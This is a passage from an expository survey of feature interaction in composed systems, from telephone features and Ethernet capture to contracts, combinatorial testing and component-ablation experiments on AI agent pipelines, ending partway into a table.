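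In his first case study, he used the general approach and found the interactions he already knew about, plus two he had overlooked when writing the specification. He recommends using both approaches. Calder and colleagues agree that general symptoms may be better for finding unpredicted conflicts, but they judged in 2002 that most published work with formal methods was still at the proof-of-concept stage. They also point out that a result applies only to the formal model, which may leave out something the real network does.

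### Verified pairs and missing requirements

Checking every pair of components does not guarantee that a larger system will work. Rushby supposes that engineers have verified that A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. They may still find that A, B and C together fail to deliver P, because C affects how A and B interact.

Suppose a car's brake controller receives wheel speeds from a sensor and maintenance records from a logger, all over one cable. Tests confirm that the car brakes in time when only the controller and sensor are connected, and that the controller stores every record when only it and the logger are connected. The logger then develops a fault and sends each record a thousand times. The controller still stores every record, but the wheel speeds arrive late, so the car brakes late even though the controller and sensor are working correctly. Rushby says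 the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines because this kind of interaction can be overlooked.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a related result for AI systems with several tools. The paper represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which says that certain capabilities together produce another. To find everything a system can do, one starts with its capabilities and keeps adding what the rules produce until nothing new appears. Suppose that an agent that can both read event titles and e-mail colleagues can reveal a medical appointment. An agent with only one of those two abilities is safe, but an agent with both is not. If a rule requires three capabilities, every pair can be safe while all three together are unsafe, as in Rushby's argument.

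Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and the counterexample deliberately small. He examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. Combinations therefore matter in ordinary tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. The method also depends on someone having written the rule that links event titles and e-mail to a leak.

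Rushby treats missing requirements as a separate case. Engineers verify P, Q and R for the whole system, but it fails because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to require. Trying to verify S would have revealed the fault, but further checking against P, Q and R will not. A search for general symptoms helps if S is something like "the system never deadlocks", but not if S is "colleagues must not learn why the meeting moved".

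### Avoidance, detection and resolution

Besides detecting interactions, engineers can design a system so that some cannot happen, or decide in advance how to handle those that do. Researchers call the first approach avoidance and the second resolution.

Isolation is the simplest form of avoidance. Kästner and colleagues give the example of Android, where apps mostly cannot read each other's files or see each other's screens. Rushby recommends isolation against unintended pathways, such as one component overwriting another's memory or taking all the processor's time. Isolation cannot block pathways through the physical world, and he mentions Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. A Concorde was lost in 2000 after debris from a burst tyre ruptured a tank. Isolation can also block useful interactions. Preventing a calendar agent's e-mail tool from receiving anything from the calendar would stop it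 from leaking appointments, but would also stop it from telling anyone about a meeting.

Distributed feature composition, an architecture that Zave and Michael Jackson designed for telephone networks, lets features communicate only in restricted ways. Each feature is a separate box on the path of a call, and a router orders the boxes by priority. A box sends its neighbours the same kinds of signal that telephones exchange, so it needs no information about which other features are present. In *About Feature Interaction*, Zave describes feature interaction as a by-product of building features separately, so the architecture has rules for managing five classes of interaction and does not try to eliminate them all.

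A fixed priority is the simplest form of resolution. In the WordPress example, the smiley plugin destroys the end of a weather tag, so the weather plugin should always run first. But someone has to discover each conflict and choose an order, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. Calder and colleagues add that the necessary information may not be available when different companies supply the features.

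One prototype needs no advance information. Its feature manager, a program that watches the network, assumes an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It tries out the possible responses, undoes them, and then commits to one according to a precedence rule. In other systems, the features negotiate by exchanging proposals. Many systems end the call, which Calder and colleagues defend because losing a single call does little harm and a clever resolution might confuse people more. Stopping partway is harder to defend when an AI agent has already changed half of somebody's files.

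In a car, cruise control, emergency braking and a map-based speed limiter may each request a different speed. A developer could write a rule for every pair of features, or one rule for the speed itself, such as "always choose the lowest". Bocovich and Atlee develop the second option in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*. One rule then settles a whole class of conflicts, including those with features not yet invented. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2016), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, tried this in a driving simulator with 15 features. Those features form 105 pairs, but they needed only three rules, one for each of the three outputs they studied.

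The method works because speed is a number and the lowest speed is usually the safest. Choosing the lowest speed could still be wrong if a lorry is close behind. It is difficult to say what "lowest" would mean for an assistant's reply, though asking the user before sending might be a reasonable default when two components disagree about an e-mail.

### When components are learned

These methods mostly start from a description of what each component does or should do. A trained component may have no such description, and a test score can't replace it. In the tax program that Kästner and colleagues use for comparison, the whole return is right if each step is right for its input. But if two trained components form a chain and each is right on 95% of its test examples, we can't conclude that the chain is right about 90% of the time, because the second component receives the first's outputs,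 including its mistakes, and was tested on other inputs.

Correcting a fault in one step of the tax program should not make the final return less accurate unless it exposes another existing fault. This expectation can fail with trained components. In an image-captioning experiment, some captions became worse after researchers corrected the output of an earlier component.

Kästner and colleagues use the WordPress plugins to show why even ordinary components can be hard to specify. If each plugin's author specified that the plugin receives the blog post exactly as the user wrote it, no two plugins could run on the same post, because the second would receive text that the first had changed. If the author instead allowed for any changes by earlier plugins, the author could promise almost nothing about the result, since an earlier plugin might have deleted the weather tag. A useful specification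 lies somewhere in between, and writing one requires knowing which other plugins people will install.

Engineers have managed with incomplete specifications for decades, so Kästner and colleagues suggest using whatever is available:

- A list of goals can reveal conflicts in a smart home, where one device heats a room and another opens the window to cool it.
- A list of resources can show that a smart switch controls the power supply of a heater.
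- A test can state what a component should contribute in any combination. The weather plugin's author could supply a post containing the weather tag and require a forecast to appear, and this test would fail as soon as someone activated the smiley plugin.

A similar test for a self-driving car could use pictures of obvious traffic lights, which the system should recognise whatever its other components do. Kästner and colleagues nevertheless expect more from isolation and default resolutions than from partial specifications, because even weak specifications are hard to write for trained components. They also note that developers sometimes train another model to combine the outputs of several components. This model may learn to compensate for the components' mistakes, but then the model resolving the interactions has no specification either.

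Instructions to language models are usually written in ordinary prose. *Specifications* (2024), a position paper on building systems from these models, distinguishes a statement of what a task should accomplish from the information needed to check whether an output is correct. It finds that both are ambiguous for most tasks. For example, a developer can write "be helpful to colleagues" in a prompt without deciding whether a helpful e-mail should give reasons.

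Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, try to recover partial specifications from such prose. Their system works on skills, the instruction folders that users add to coding agents, and follows much the same steps as the telephone methods. A language model splits each skill into separate requirements and labels each one with a type, such as format or tool use, and the situations in which it applies. The system selects pairs of requirements that share a type and apply in overlapping situations, then asks a model whether each pair conflicts. If conflicting requirements belong to different stages of the work, the merged skill specifies when to follow each, and otherwise it specifies which takes priority.

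On three benchmarks, agents with the merged skills completed 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points more tasks than agents whose skills a model had merged by rewriting, criticising and revising the text. However, a human audit found that the initial selection had missed 24 incompatible pairs, and a second pass, which reconsidered doubtful exclusions, recovered only 14 of them. Because the system compares requirements two at a time, it could also miss a conflict that arises only when three are combined.

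### Goals for the whole and goals for the parts

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) uses "emergence" to mean behaviour that satisfies the goal the designer gives each agent but violates the designer's goal for the whole system. This gap between specifications arises because the designer has to translate one global goal into local ones, and each agent may see only part of the situation. Training adds another source of error, since a trained agent may not fully satisfy even its local goal.

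They demonstrate this with two agents on a small grid. In one task, the agents have to collect coins in as few steps as possible, and each heads for the nearest coin. Sometimes both choose the same one, and the agent that arrives second then follows the other around the grid without collecting anything. In the other, the agents start in different rooms, and each has to reach a target in the opposite room. They arrive at the only door at the same moment and block it until the run ends.

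The doorway case is a deadlock, so a search for general symptoms would find it without anyone stating F*. The chase contains no deadlock or endless loop and counts as a fault only because the designer wanted the agents to be quick, so a checker would need that requirement to be specified.

Altmann and colleagues trained each agent separately and then ran them together, as might happen with products from different companies. Fifteen of 20 random coin arrangements led to the wasteful behaviour. They then changed the local goals so that a coin was less attractive to an agent if the other agent was in the way, which saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, one trained agent learned to visit an extra square first, and both reached their targets in 13 steps on average.

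With these changes, a designer can remove the behaviour without giving every agent a view of the whole grid. But the researchers chose the changes after watching the agents fail, and they acknowledge assuming that F* is known accurately. The behaviour fits the term "feature interaction" quite well, since it appears only when both agents are present and disappears when their effect on each other is adjusted.

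### Contracts for agent components

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose written contracts for the parts of AI systems. The simplest kind, in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), lists an agent's role, the inputs it needs, and the outputs it must produce. For example, a reviewer agent's contract might require code as input and a review as output. Checking the agent's work against this contract would detect a missing review, but wouldn't test whether the review was any good.

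An assume-guarantee contract states what a component may rely on and what it must do in return. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent may assume that another service supplies valid authorisation data, and it must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. A supervisor can check this from the record of the agent's tool calls, without a specification of the language model inside the agent.

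Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, calculate what a new component must do from the contracts of the components around it. Suppose that the whole system must achieve G in any environment that satisfies A, and that the existing components guarantee g as long as their own assumptions, a, hold. The contract for the missing component is then, roughly:

- Assume A, and assume that the existing components deliver g as long as a holds.
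- Guarantee G, and also keep a true.

People tend to leave out the requirement to keep the assumption *a* true. In the case study, a simulated warehouse robot has to reach a dock without coming within 40 centimetres of a worker. Its person detector is accurate only if the robot turns slower than about 46 degrees per second while someone is in view. The component that estimates the robot's position has a similar limit before each stop. A new controller could therefore drive correctly according to the reports it receives but make those reports wrong by turning too fast.

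The researchers tested 384 controller designs. Only 12 met the calculated contract, and all 12 kept the worker safe even when the other components made the largest errors their contracts allowed. When the requirement covered only the robot's mission, 112 designs passed, but 88 of them were unsafe under the same conditions. The mission-only tests had replaced the other components with perfect stand-ins, whose reports stay accurate however fast the robot turns. Damera and colleagues prove that no number of tests with perfect stand-ins can separate all the unsafe designs from the safe ones. Stand-ins like these can help trace a known surprise to its source, but passing a test with them does not rule out an interaction.

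Ordinary tests of the complete robot were not enough either. A language model working from the mission-only requirement chose one of the unsafe designs, which passed all 30 standard runs. The researchers then searched for conditions in which the other components were near their permitted limits. Under those conditions, the robot came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once within 14 centimetres.

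The calculated contract was also stricter than necessary. The mission-only requirement had allowed 24 safe designs, so the calculated contract must have rejected at least 12 of them. The language model also chose a safe design when the researchers described the system's goal and the other components' limits to it in plain words. That was a single choice, but it leaves open how much of the benefit came from the calculation and how much came simply from telling the designer about the limits.

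It is unclear how far the method extends to assistants. The robot's limits are speeds and distances, and the researchers set some of them by adding a margin to the largest value they recorded. The e-mail tool in the calendar agent would need an assumption such as "the text contains nothing private that the recipients do not already know", which no sensor can measure. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves guarantees about the components around the agent, so it does not need to describe the agent itself, and it relies on isolation to extend the proofs to any agent. It does not cover shared resources, which it leaves to more general forms of composition, but the parts of an assistant share the text that goes into the model.

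Other contracts require only that a component follow its rules with a certain probability. Developers then multiply these probabilities to estimate the reliability of the whole system, which is valid only if the components fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed, so a second copy is a poor safeguard against the mistakes of the first. With that overlap, if each agent fails on 10% of tasks, both fail on about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

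Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, though choosing one from a different company gave no significant further reduction. If developers don't assume that components fail independently, they often can't guarantee any reliability. Four components that each work 75% of the time might each fail on a different quarter of the tasks, so the whole system would never work. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible reliability by measuring how often components succeed together. For one four-stage system, increasing the number of these measurements from ten to fourteen raised the reliability they could guarantee from about 25% to 41%.

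## Failure catalogues from telephone networks and other software

Formal methods predict interactions from descriptions of the components. Engineers have also collected cases of interactions from telephone networks, operating systems, web servers and medical devices. How much a collection can prove depends on how the engineers chose the cases. Some picked clear examples to explain the problem to colleagues, while others read hundreds of error reports and counted the cases they found.

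### Telephone cases and their causes

Zave's list of telephone cases consists of clear examples. Besides the holiday auto-reply that gave away Bob's address, it contains a dozen bad interactions, several of them with variants. She also names eight common causes. She doesn't match the cases to the causes, but four of the cases show how much the causes can differ:

- Conflicting requirements: Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has switched on "do not disturb". Her phone rings anyway, because her feature ignores forwarded calls. Bob wanted someone to answer, and Carol wanted quiet.
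- Contention: a traveller uses a credit-card calling feature to reach a voice-mail service, which expects the "#" key as a command. The credit-card feature gets the "#" first and treats it as a request to end the call and start another.
- A broken assumption: call waiting interrupts every channel to the person on hold, which makes sense if all calls are voice-only. On a video call it stops the picture as well, although only the sound had to stop.
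- Timing: Alice and Bob each ask a "call as soon as possible" feature to connect them to the other. When both phones are free, both requests start at about the same moment, and neither manages to reach both people. Each waits the same short time and tries again, so they go on failing while both phones sit idle.

Timing isn't among Zave's eight causes, and some cases have more than one cause. In one such case, a conference server rings Alice at 2 p.m., and her "find me" feature plays a recorded message while it looks for her. The server treats the recording as a person, asks it for a PIN, and hangs up before Alice can answer.

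A list like this is good evidence that interactions happen and take many forms, but it doesn't show how often they happen, because it doesn't count the calls or feature pairs that worked. The 1993 benchmark by Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues has the same limitation. Its 22 examples fall under three broad causes: features that break each other's assumptions, limits in what the network supports, and problems that arise in any distributed system.

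Classifying cases by cause is useful mainly because different causes need different remedies. In *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, Keck and Kuehn (1998) surveyed the previous ten years of research from what they call the "emergence level view". "Emergence" here means only how an interaction arises, and doesn't imply that it is mysterious. Two requirements can conflict as soon as someone writes them down, whereas contention for a resource may depend on the network's equipment. Keck and Kuehn use this variety of causes to explain why no single approach can deal with the whole problem.

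Changes in technology support their view, since a new network removes some causes and leaves others. Calder and colleagues cite work showing that a more distributed design eliminates interactions caused by limited network support. But Zave expected internet telephony to relieve only one of her eight causes, the use of one signal for several purposes. AI assistants are probably similar. If a model can read longer inputs, memories and search results may no longer compete for space, but the model will still receive contradictory instructions if two components supply them.

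### The detection contests of 1998 and 2000

Researchers usually tested their detection tools on examples they chose themselves. To compare the tools on the same examples, the organisers of a 1998 workshop held a contest. According to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), entrants had to use automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features, working from the features' requirements. They received ten features in February and had five months to analyse them. In July they received two more and had about two weeks to find the new interactions. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) reports that six entrants submitted results.

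Twelve features form 66 pairs, and another 12 combinations arise when two subscribers have the same feature, making 78 in total. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes the winning entry, which tested all of them by simulation. One program simulated four telephone users who picked up, hung up, dialled and flashed the hook at random, but only in possible sequences, so nobody could hang up twice without picking up in between. Another program checked for violations of written properties, such as "the caller's number appears when the phone starts to ring". Each combination went through about a million test cases.

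The tool reported 83 interactions. The contest committee judged entries against its own list of the interactions it believed to exist. Du Bousquet writes that about three quarters of the 83 were valid, 14 were invalid, and the tool missed 19. (Those figures leave about seven reports unaccounted for.) The best tool in the contest therefore found a little over three quarters of the committee's list.

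Most of the disagreements were about what the features were supposed to do. One feature, "teen line", blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. Du Bousquet's team inferred that the subscriber shouldn't be charged for any calls during those hours. A subscriber who also forwards incoming calls pays for the forwarded part of each call, so the tool reported an interaction. The committee rejected this interaction because it didn't consider "no charges" a requirement of the feature.

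The tool also missed interactions because of requirements that nobody had stated. With most features, hanging up ends the call, but with call waiting it may not. The feature descriptions did not specify when a call ends, so the team wrote no property about it for the tool to check.

Even the number of interactions between two features could depend on how the team combined them. Suppose Alice has caller display and forwards her calls to Bob, who also has caller display. When Carol rings Alice, Carol's number appears on Alice's phone, which isn't ringing, but not on Bob's, which is. Du Bousquet counts these as two interactions. But if the simulation gives forwarding priority over display, forwarding suppresses the number on Alice's phone, and the tool finds only one. The team found more interactions when it let both features produce output and marked any clash between them.

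The contest is better evidence about detection than a list of examples, because the entrants didn't choose the features and a committee checked their answers. But the number of interactions it counted depends partly on how many requirements people thought of. This is a bigger problem for counting interactions in an AI assistant, where far fewer requirements are written down.

The organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest, held in 2000, hoped it would produce a catalogue of interactions. They also encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features, which the first contest had left out. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000), in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)*, report that the second contest attracted "several submissions". Calder and colleagues credit the two contests with finding unexpected interactions. They say most other published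 tests used cases the researchers already knew about, and a tool that finds known cases may still be poor at finding new ones.

### What reached working networks

Telephone companies had been dealing with interactions, mostly by hand, long before the contests. Reiff-Marganiec explains in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (2002) that experienced designers could spot interactions while there were few features and one company made most of them. This became harder as features multiplied and the market opened to competitors. Designers could not read other companies' code, and the documentation for old switching software was often missing or out of date.

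When Calder and colleagues reviewed the research in 2002, it had done little to replace these designers. They listed 18 techniques adapted from software engineering. Developers had tried four of them at industrial scale and nine in case studies, and had published no experiments on the other five. Many researchers had come to accept that automated tools could only guide a thorough manual analysis, by ruling out unlikely combinations so that people could concentrate on the rest.

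Detecting interactions in running networks seemed to avoid the main difficulty, because engineers didn't have to know every feature in advance. In one design, engineers run each feature alone in an isolated network and record a "signature" of its behaviour. A program in the live network then uses these signatures to detect and resolve interactions. In another, each feature posts its intended actions on a shared "blackboard", where other features can change them until all the features share a common goal. The Canadian company Mitel used this method in a product called MediaPath. Calder and colleagues found only one other industrial implementation of run-time detection, called Touring Machine, and no conclusive study of how well either system worked.

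They could only guess why companies had not adopted these methods more widely. Checking for interactions slows down a live network, and the changes to its design may have cost too much. Engineers may also have been handling interactions well enough at the design stage. Wider adoption would have helped the catalogues as well as the networks, because a program that logged every interaction on live calls would have shown how often interactions occur, which nobody can learn from a list of examples.

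Calder and colleagues thought the research had greatly improved people's understanding of the problem, though they also gave the pessimistic verdict that the problem was unresolved and "we have failed thus far". They assumed that companies were using some of the methods without saying so. Competition made companies reluctant to discuss how they worked, so outsiders could not easily judge what the research had achieved. The same secrecy presumably kept many failures out of the catalogues.

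### Emergent misbehaviour in computer systems

While telephone engineers were collecting feature interactions, people who built operating systems and computer networks were running into similar problems under another name. Mogul's 2006 paper, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that is not easily predictable from the behaviour of the components. His categories of misbehaviour include thrashing, unwanted synchronisation, unwanted oscillation, deadlock, and livelock, in which components stay busy without making progress. He wanted researchers to classify such cases and their causes so that they could build better tools for predicting and diagnosing them.

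The examples differ from most telephone cases in their effects. Rushby notes in *Emergent Misbehavior* that they mostly involve lost performance or fairness and seldom outright failure. This makes faults harder to identify than when a call simply fails to reach Carol, because someone has to decide how slow a network may become before it counts as faulty.

Several of the cases are interactions that an engineer can trace, and thrashing is a simple example. Two programs may each fit in a computer's memory but together need more than it has, so the computer spends most of its time copying data to and from disk. Anyone who knows how much memory each program uses can predict this by addition, and closing either program stops it.

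Another case involves "route flap damping", a rule that makes internet routers ignore a route for a while if it keeps changing. When a link fails and recovers, routers may announce several alternative routes in quick succession before settling on one. Routers further away can then wrongly classify the route as unstable and keep ignoring it after it has recovered. The damping rule and the search for alternatives each serve a sensible purpose, and the problem disappears if engineers turn the damping off. This is an unforeseen interaction under the working classification given earlier.

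The "capture effect" in older Ethernet networks is less obvious, but a short calculation explains it. Several computers share one cable. If two transmit at once, each waits a random number of time slots before trying again. After the first collision over a message, a computer picks 0 or 1. After the second collision over that message, it picks a number from 0 to 3, and the range doubles with each further collision.

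Suppose computers A and B collide and A wins the retry. A has another message ready, so they collide again. This is the first collision for A's new message, so A picks 0 or 1, but it is the second for B's old message, so B picks from 0 to 3. A has the lower number in five of the eight equally likely outcomes, B has it in one, and they tie in two, so A is five times as likely as B to win the round. If A wins, its advantage in the next round is 13 to 1. One computer can hold the cable for a long time while the other waits, although both follow the same rule correctly. The rule does clear collisions, so the result is a fault only if the network is also supposed to share the cable fairly. If nobody wrote that down, the case involves an unstated requirement as well as an interaction.

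Other cases look more like collective patterns. London's Millennium Footbridge began to sway from side to side when crowds crossed it on its opening day in 2000. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the bridge sway more. Replacing one walker with another would have made no difference, so the pattern passes one of the three tests for the residual class. But it doesn't belong in that class, because engineers later found a formula for the number of walkers at which the swaying starts, and predicting the pattern no longer takes a simulation.

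Unwanted synchronisation comes closest to emergence. Routers that send updates at regular intervals can gradually synchronise until they all transmit at once and congest the network. The pattern is a property of the group, and it persists when someone replaces a router with an equivalent one. Even so, researchers have modelled the process mathematically, and engineers can prevent it by adding a random delay to each router's timer.

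Zave's list contains a small version of the same fault. The two "call as soon as possible" requests keep failing because they retry at the same time, and a random delay would probably fix them too. Nothing in the event itself settles whether to call it a feature interaction, as Zave does, or livelock or unwanted synchronisation, which would make it emergent in Mogul's terms.

In *11/3 Reviews*, Gomez (2009), one of several Brown University students who reviewed Mogul's paper for a course, couldn't see how emergent misbehaviour differed from a design flaw. An ant knows nothing about the colony, he argued, but a programmer generally has a view of the whole program, so failing to predict what it does is much the same as writing a buggy program. Another student, James Tavares, read many of the examples and thought only that somebody should fix the bug. He expected the range of emergent behaviours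 to change as programmers learned to avoid old mistakes.

Mogul anticipated this and warned against withdrawing the label from a behaviour just because someone can explain it. Even if he is right about the label, readers can't use the catalogue to judge how many surprises in computer systems resist explanation, because the cases described here all have explanations, and those are a large part of what makes the cases worth including. Readers also can't tell whether engineers called these cases emergent at the time or only after working out what had happened.

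### How many conditions trigger a failure

Error reports allow a more systematic approach, because researchers can tally all the failures reported in a project. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must hold at once for a failure to occur. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "high" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data and compared the results with earlier studies of other software.

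*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) later collected figures for six kinds of system. For each number of conditions, the table shows the percentage of failures that took that many or fewer to trigger.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | Not reported |
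| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Up to 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, so that column is weaker evidence about natural faults. In the other five systems, one or two conditions were enough to trigger most failures, and no failure needed more than six. Tests that covered every pair of conditions could still have missed 24% of the browser's failures, 30% of the server's and 38% of those in the network security products.

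One possible explanation is that programs seldom make decisions that depend on many variables. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 decision points in aircraft software and found that 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. This is only a partial explanation, because most of the systems had a larger share of failures that needed several conditions.

In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues found no clear sign that products in use fail only under rare combinations of conditions, as might be expected if testing had removed the simple faults. Failures in medical devices on the market were, if anything, easier to trigger than those in software still under development. However, the network security products in the later table were also in use, and only 17% of their failures had a single trigger, so the expectation may hold for some kinds of product.

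These figures are the best available evidence of how complicated failures tend to be, but they don't measure feature interaction directly. A condition is the value of an input or setting, and several conditions may concern the same component. *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing* (Fögen and Lichter) quotes a report of a ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. That failure has two conditions, but both may be used in the same calculation.

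A failure with a single trigger can still be an interaction between components. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its horizontal velocity, which was higher than Ariane 4's, caused a number conversion to fail. Kuhn and colleagues count this as one condition. But the software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, so the failure also depended on reusing it in a new rocket.

The reports were also incomplete. The medical figures come from 15 years of product recalls in the United States, and only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough detail to count the conditions. Complicated failures may well be harder to describe, in which case they would be more common among the other 233 recalls. The browser and server figures may instead overstate the number of conditions, because some reports didn't make clear which conditions were necessary and the researchers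 made cautious assumptions.

Later work has broadly supported the pattern. Fögen and Lichter summarise further studies, including one of 242 bug reports from the MySQL database, and conclude that no failure analysed so far needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern "the interaction rule" but says there is no guarantee of finding every defect. The limit of six applies only to failures whose conditions somebody identified.

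The rule may be useful for the parts of an AI system that have a few distinct settings, such as whether the memory is on or which search tool is connected. Kuhn and colleagues reasoned mainly about variables with few possible values, and warned that the method may work less well where failures depend on the order of events. A language generator's input is a long text, and the order of its words matters. There is no agreed way to divide such a text into conditions and count them, so there is no reason yet to assume that six conditions would be enough.

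### Bugs that depend on the configuration

Studies of configuration bugs come closer to feature interaction, because they record which features must be switched on or off for a bug to appear. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has thousands of optional features, and those who build it choose which to include. A "variability bug" appears in only some of the resulting versions. In *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski collected examples by reading developers' bug fixes, to give other researchers real cases for testing their tools.

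The same group later extended the collection to 98 bugs, adding cases from the Apache web server, the BusyBox toolkit and Marlin, which controls 3D printers. *Variability Bugs in Highly Configurable Systems* (2018) reports that disabling a feature triggers many of these bugs. For example, one feature might prepare a table that another reads, so the second fails in a version built without the first. A test with every feature on will not reveal the fault, and neither will a test of the first feature alone. The researchers suggest also testing versions in which every feature is on except one.

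This finding matters when developers try to trace an interaction by removing components one at a time, because removing a component can introduce a new fault as well as eliminate an old one. If a calendar agent starts to fail after a developer removes its memory, the memory may have been preventing the failure, or other components may have depended on it.

Developers had confirmed each of the 98 bugs by fixing it. But a collection made from fixes leaves out any bug that developers haven't noticed, couldn't reproduce, or avoided by telling users to turn a feature off. It also can't be used to estimate how common such bugs are, because the researchers looked for varied examples rather than drawing a random sample. In a 2013 position paper, after more than two decades of research on feature interaction, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote that researchers still knew too little about which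 kinds of interaction occur in real systems.

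## Experiments that replace or remove components

Researchers run the same tasks with a component present, absent or replaced, and compare the results. This gives better evidence of cause than a catalogue of failures, because the researchers choose which combinations to test. The results still depend on how they remove the component and what they measure.

### Simulated repairs to an image captioner

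*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that writes captions for photographs. The system has three components, which its developers trained separately. A detector lists words that seem to fit the photo, with a confidence score for each. A language model, which never receives the photo, turns these words into the 500 most likely sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photo and selects one.

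For one photo, the system produced "a blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photo contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and Kästner and colleagues note that this sentence ranked only 108th of the 500. The reranker had then selected it despite the weak evidence for the blender. A better result from any of the three components might have prevented the mistake, and without specifications Nushi and colleagues could not attribute it to one of them.

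They asked instead how much the captions would improve if one component worked better. Building better components would have taken a lot of work, so they paid people online to simulate the improvements. These workers corrected the detector's word lists, deleted ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system and asked workers to rate the final captions. All the corrections and ratings for 1,000 photos cost $1,850.

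| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to be the best place to start. Correcting the reranker alone could give at most 80.8% of the photos a satisfactory caption, because the rest had none among their top ten. Correcting all three components exceeded that limit, presumably because correcting the other two gave the reranker better sentences to choose from.

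Some captions got worse after workers corrected the detector's list of words. One photo showed a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the original caption was "a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Workers removed "computer" from the list, and the remaining words, including "glasses", then had the maximum score. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person in the photo. The language model had produced this caption because it assigns a low probability to a bear wearing glasses.

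This is a clear interaction, since the effect of a better word list depended on the language model that received it. But the averages in the table look almost additive. Adding the three separate gains of 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points gives a prediction of 85.3% for all three corrections together, close to the actual 86.9%. The corrections may have interfered with each other on some photos and depended on each other on others, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. Nushi and colleagues did not report results for correcting exactly two components, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

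In that experiment, nobody retrained the language model to work with better word lists. Retraining does not always help, however. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies a system of the kind used in self-driving cars, in which one component estimates depth from a pair of camera images and two others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new depth estimator had a lower average error than the old one, yet the car detector became slightly worse even after retraining. The new estimator was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away.

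The pedestrian detector mostly got worse as well, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. It had also been trained on more distant people, whose outlines had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimator improved its results. Whether the new estimator helped therefore depended on which component used it and how that component had been trained.

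### The interaction effect

Let f(A) be the system's average score with component A switched on, f(B) its score with B, f(AB) its score with both, and f(none) its score with neither. The interaction effect of A and B is:

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

This is the gain from adding B when A is present, f(AB) − f(A), minus the gain from adding B when A is absent, f(B) − f(none). If B contributes the same amount either way, the effect is zero. For three components, the formula is:

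f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none)

This is the interaction effect of A and B with C present, minus the same effect with C absent.

To calculate these effects, researchers need a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of components. They more often use ablation, which removes one component at a time from the full system. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that removing components one at a time can't reveal that two of them help only when combined. Performance would drop in both tests, so a developer might conclude that each component helps on its own.

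In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, each a paragraph of instructions in the model's prompt. Planning tells the model to plan its search for information, memory to keep track of the facts it has found, and reflection to review its progress. Tool use describes the search commands, and structured reasoning sets a format for each step. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one source. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

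| Other components | Without tool use | With tool use |
|---|---|---|
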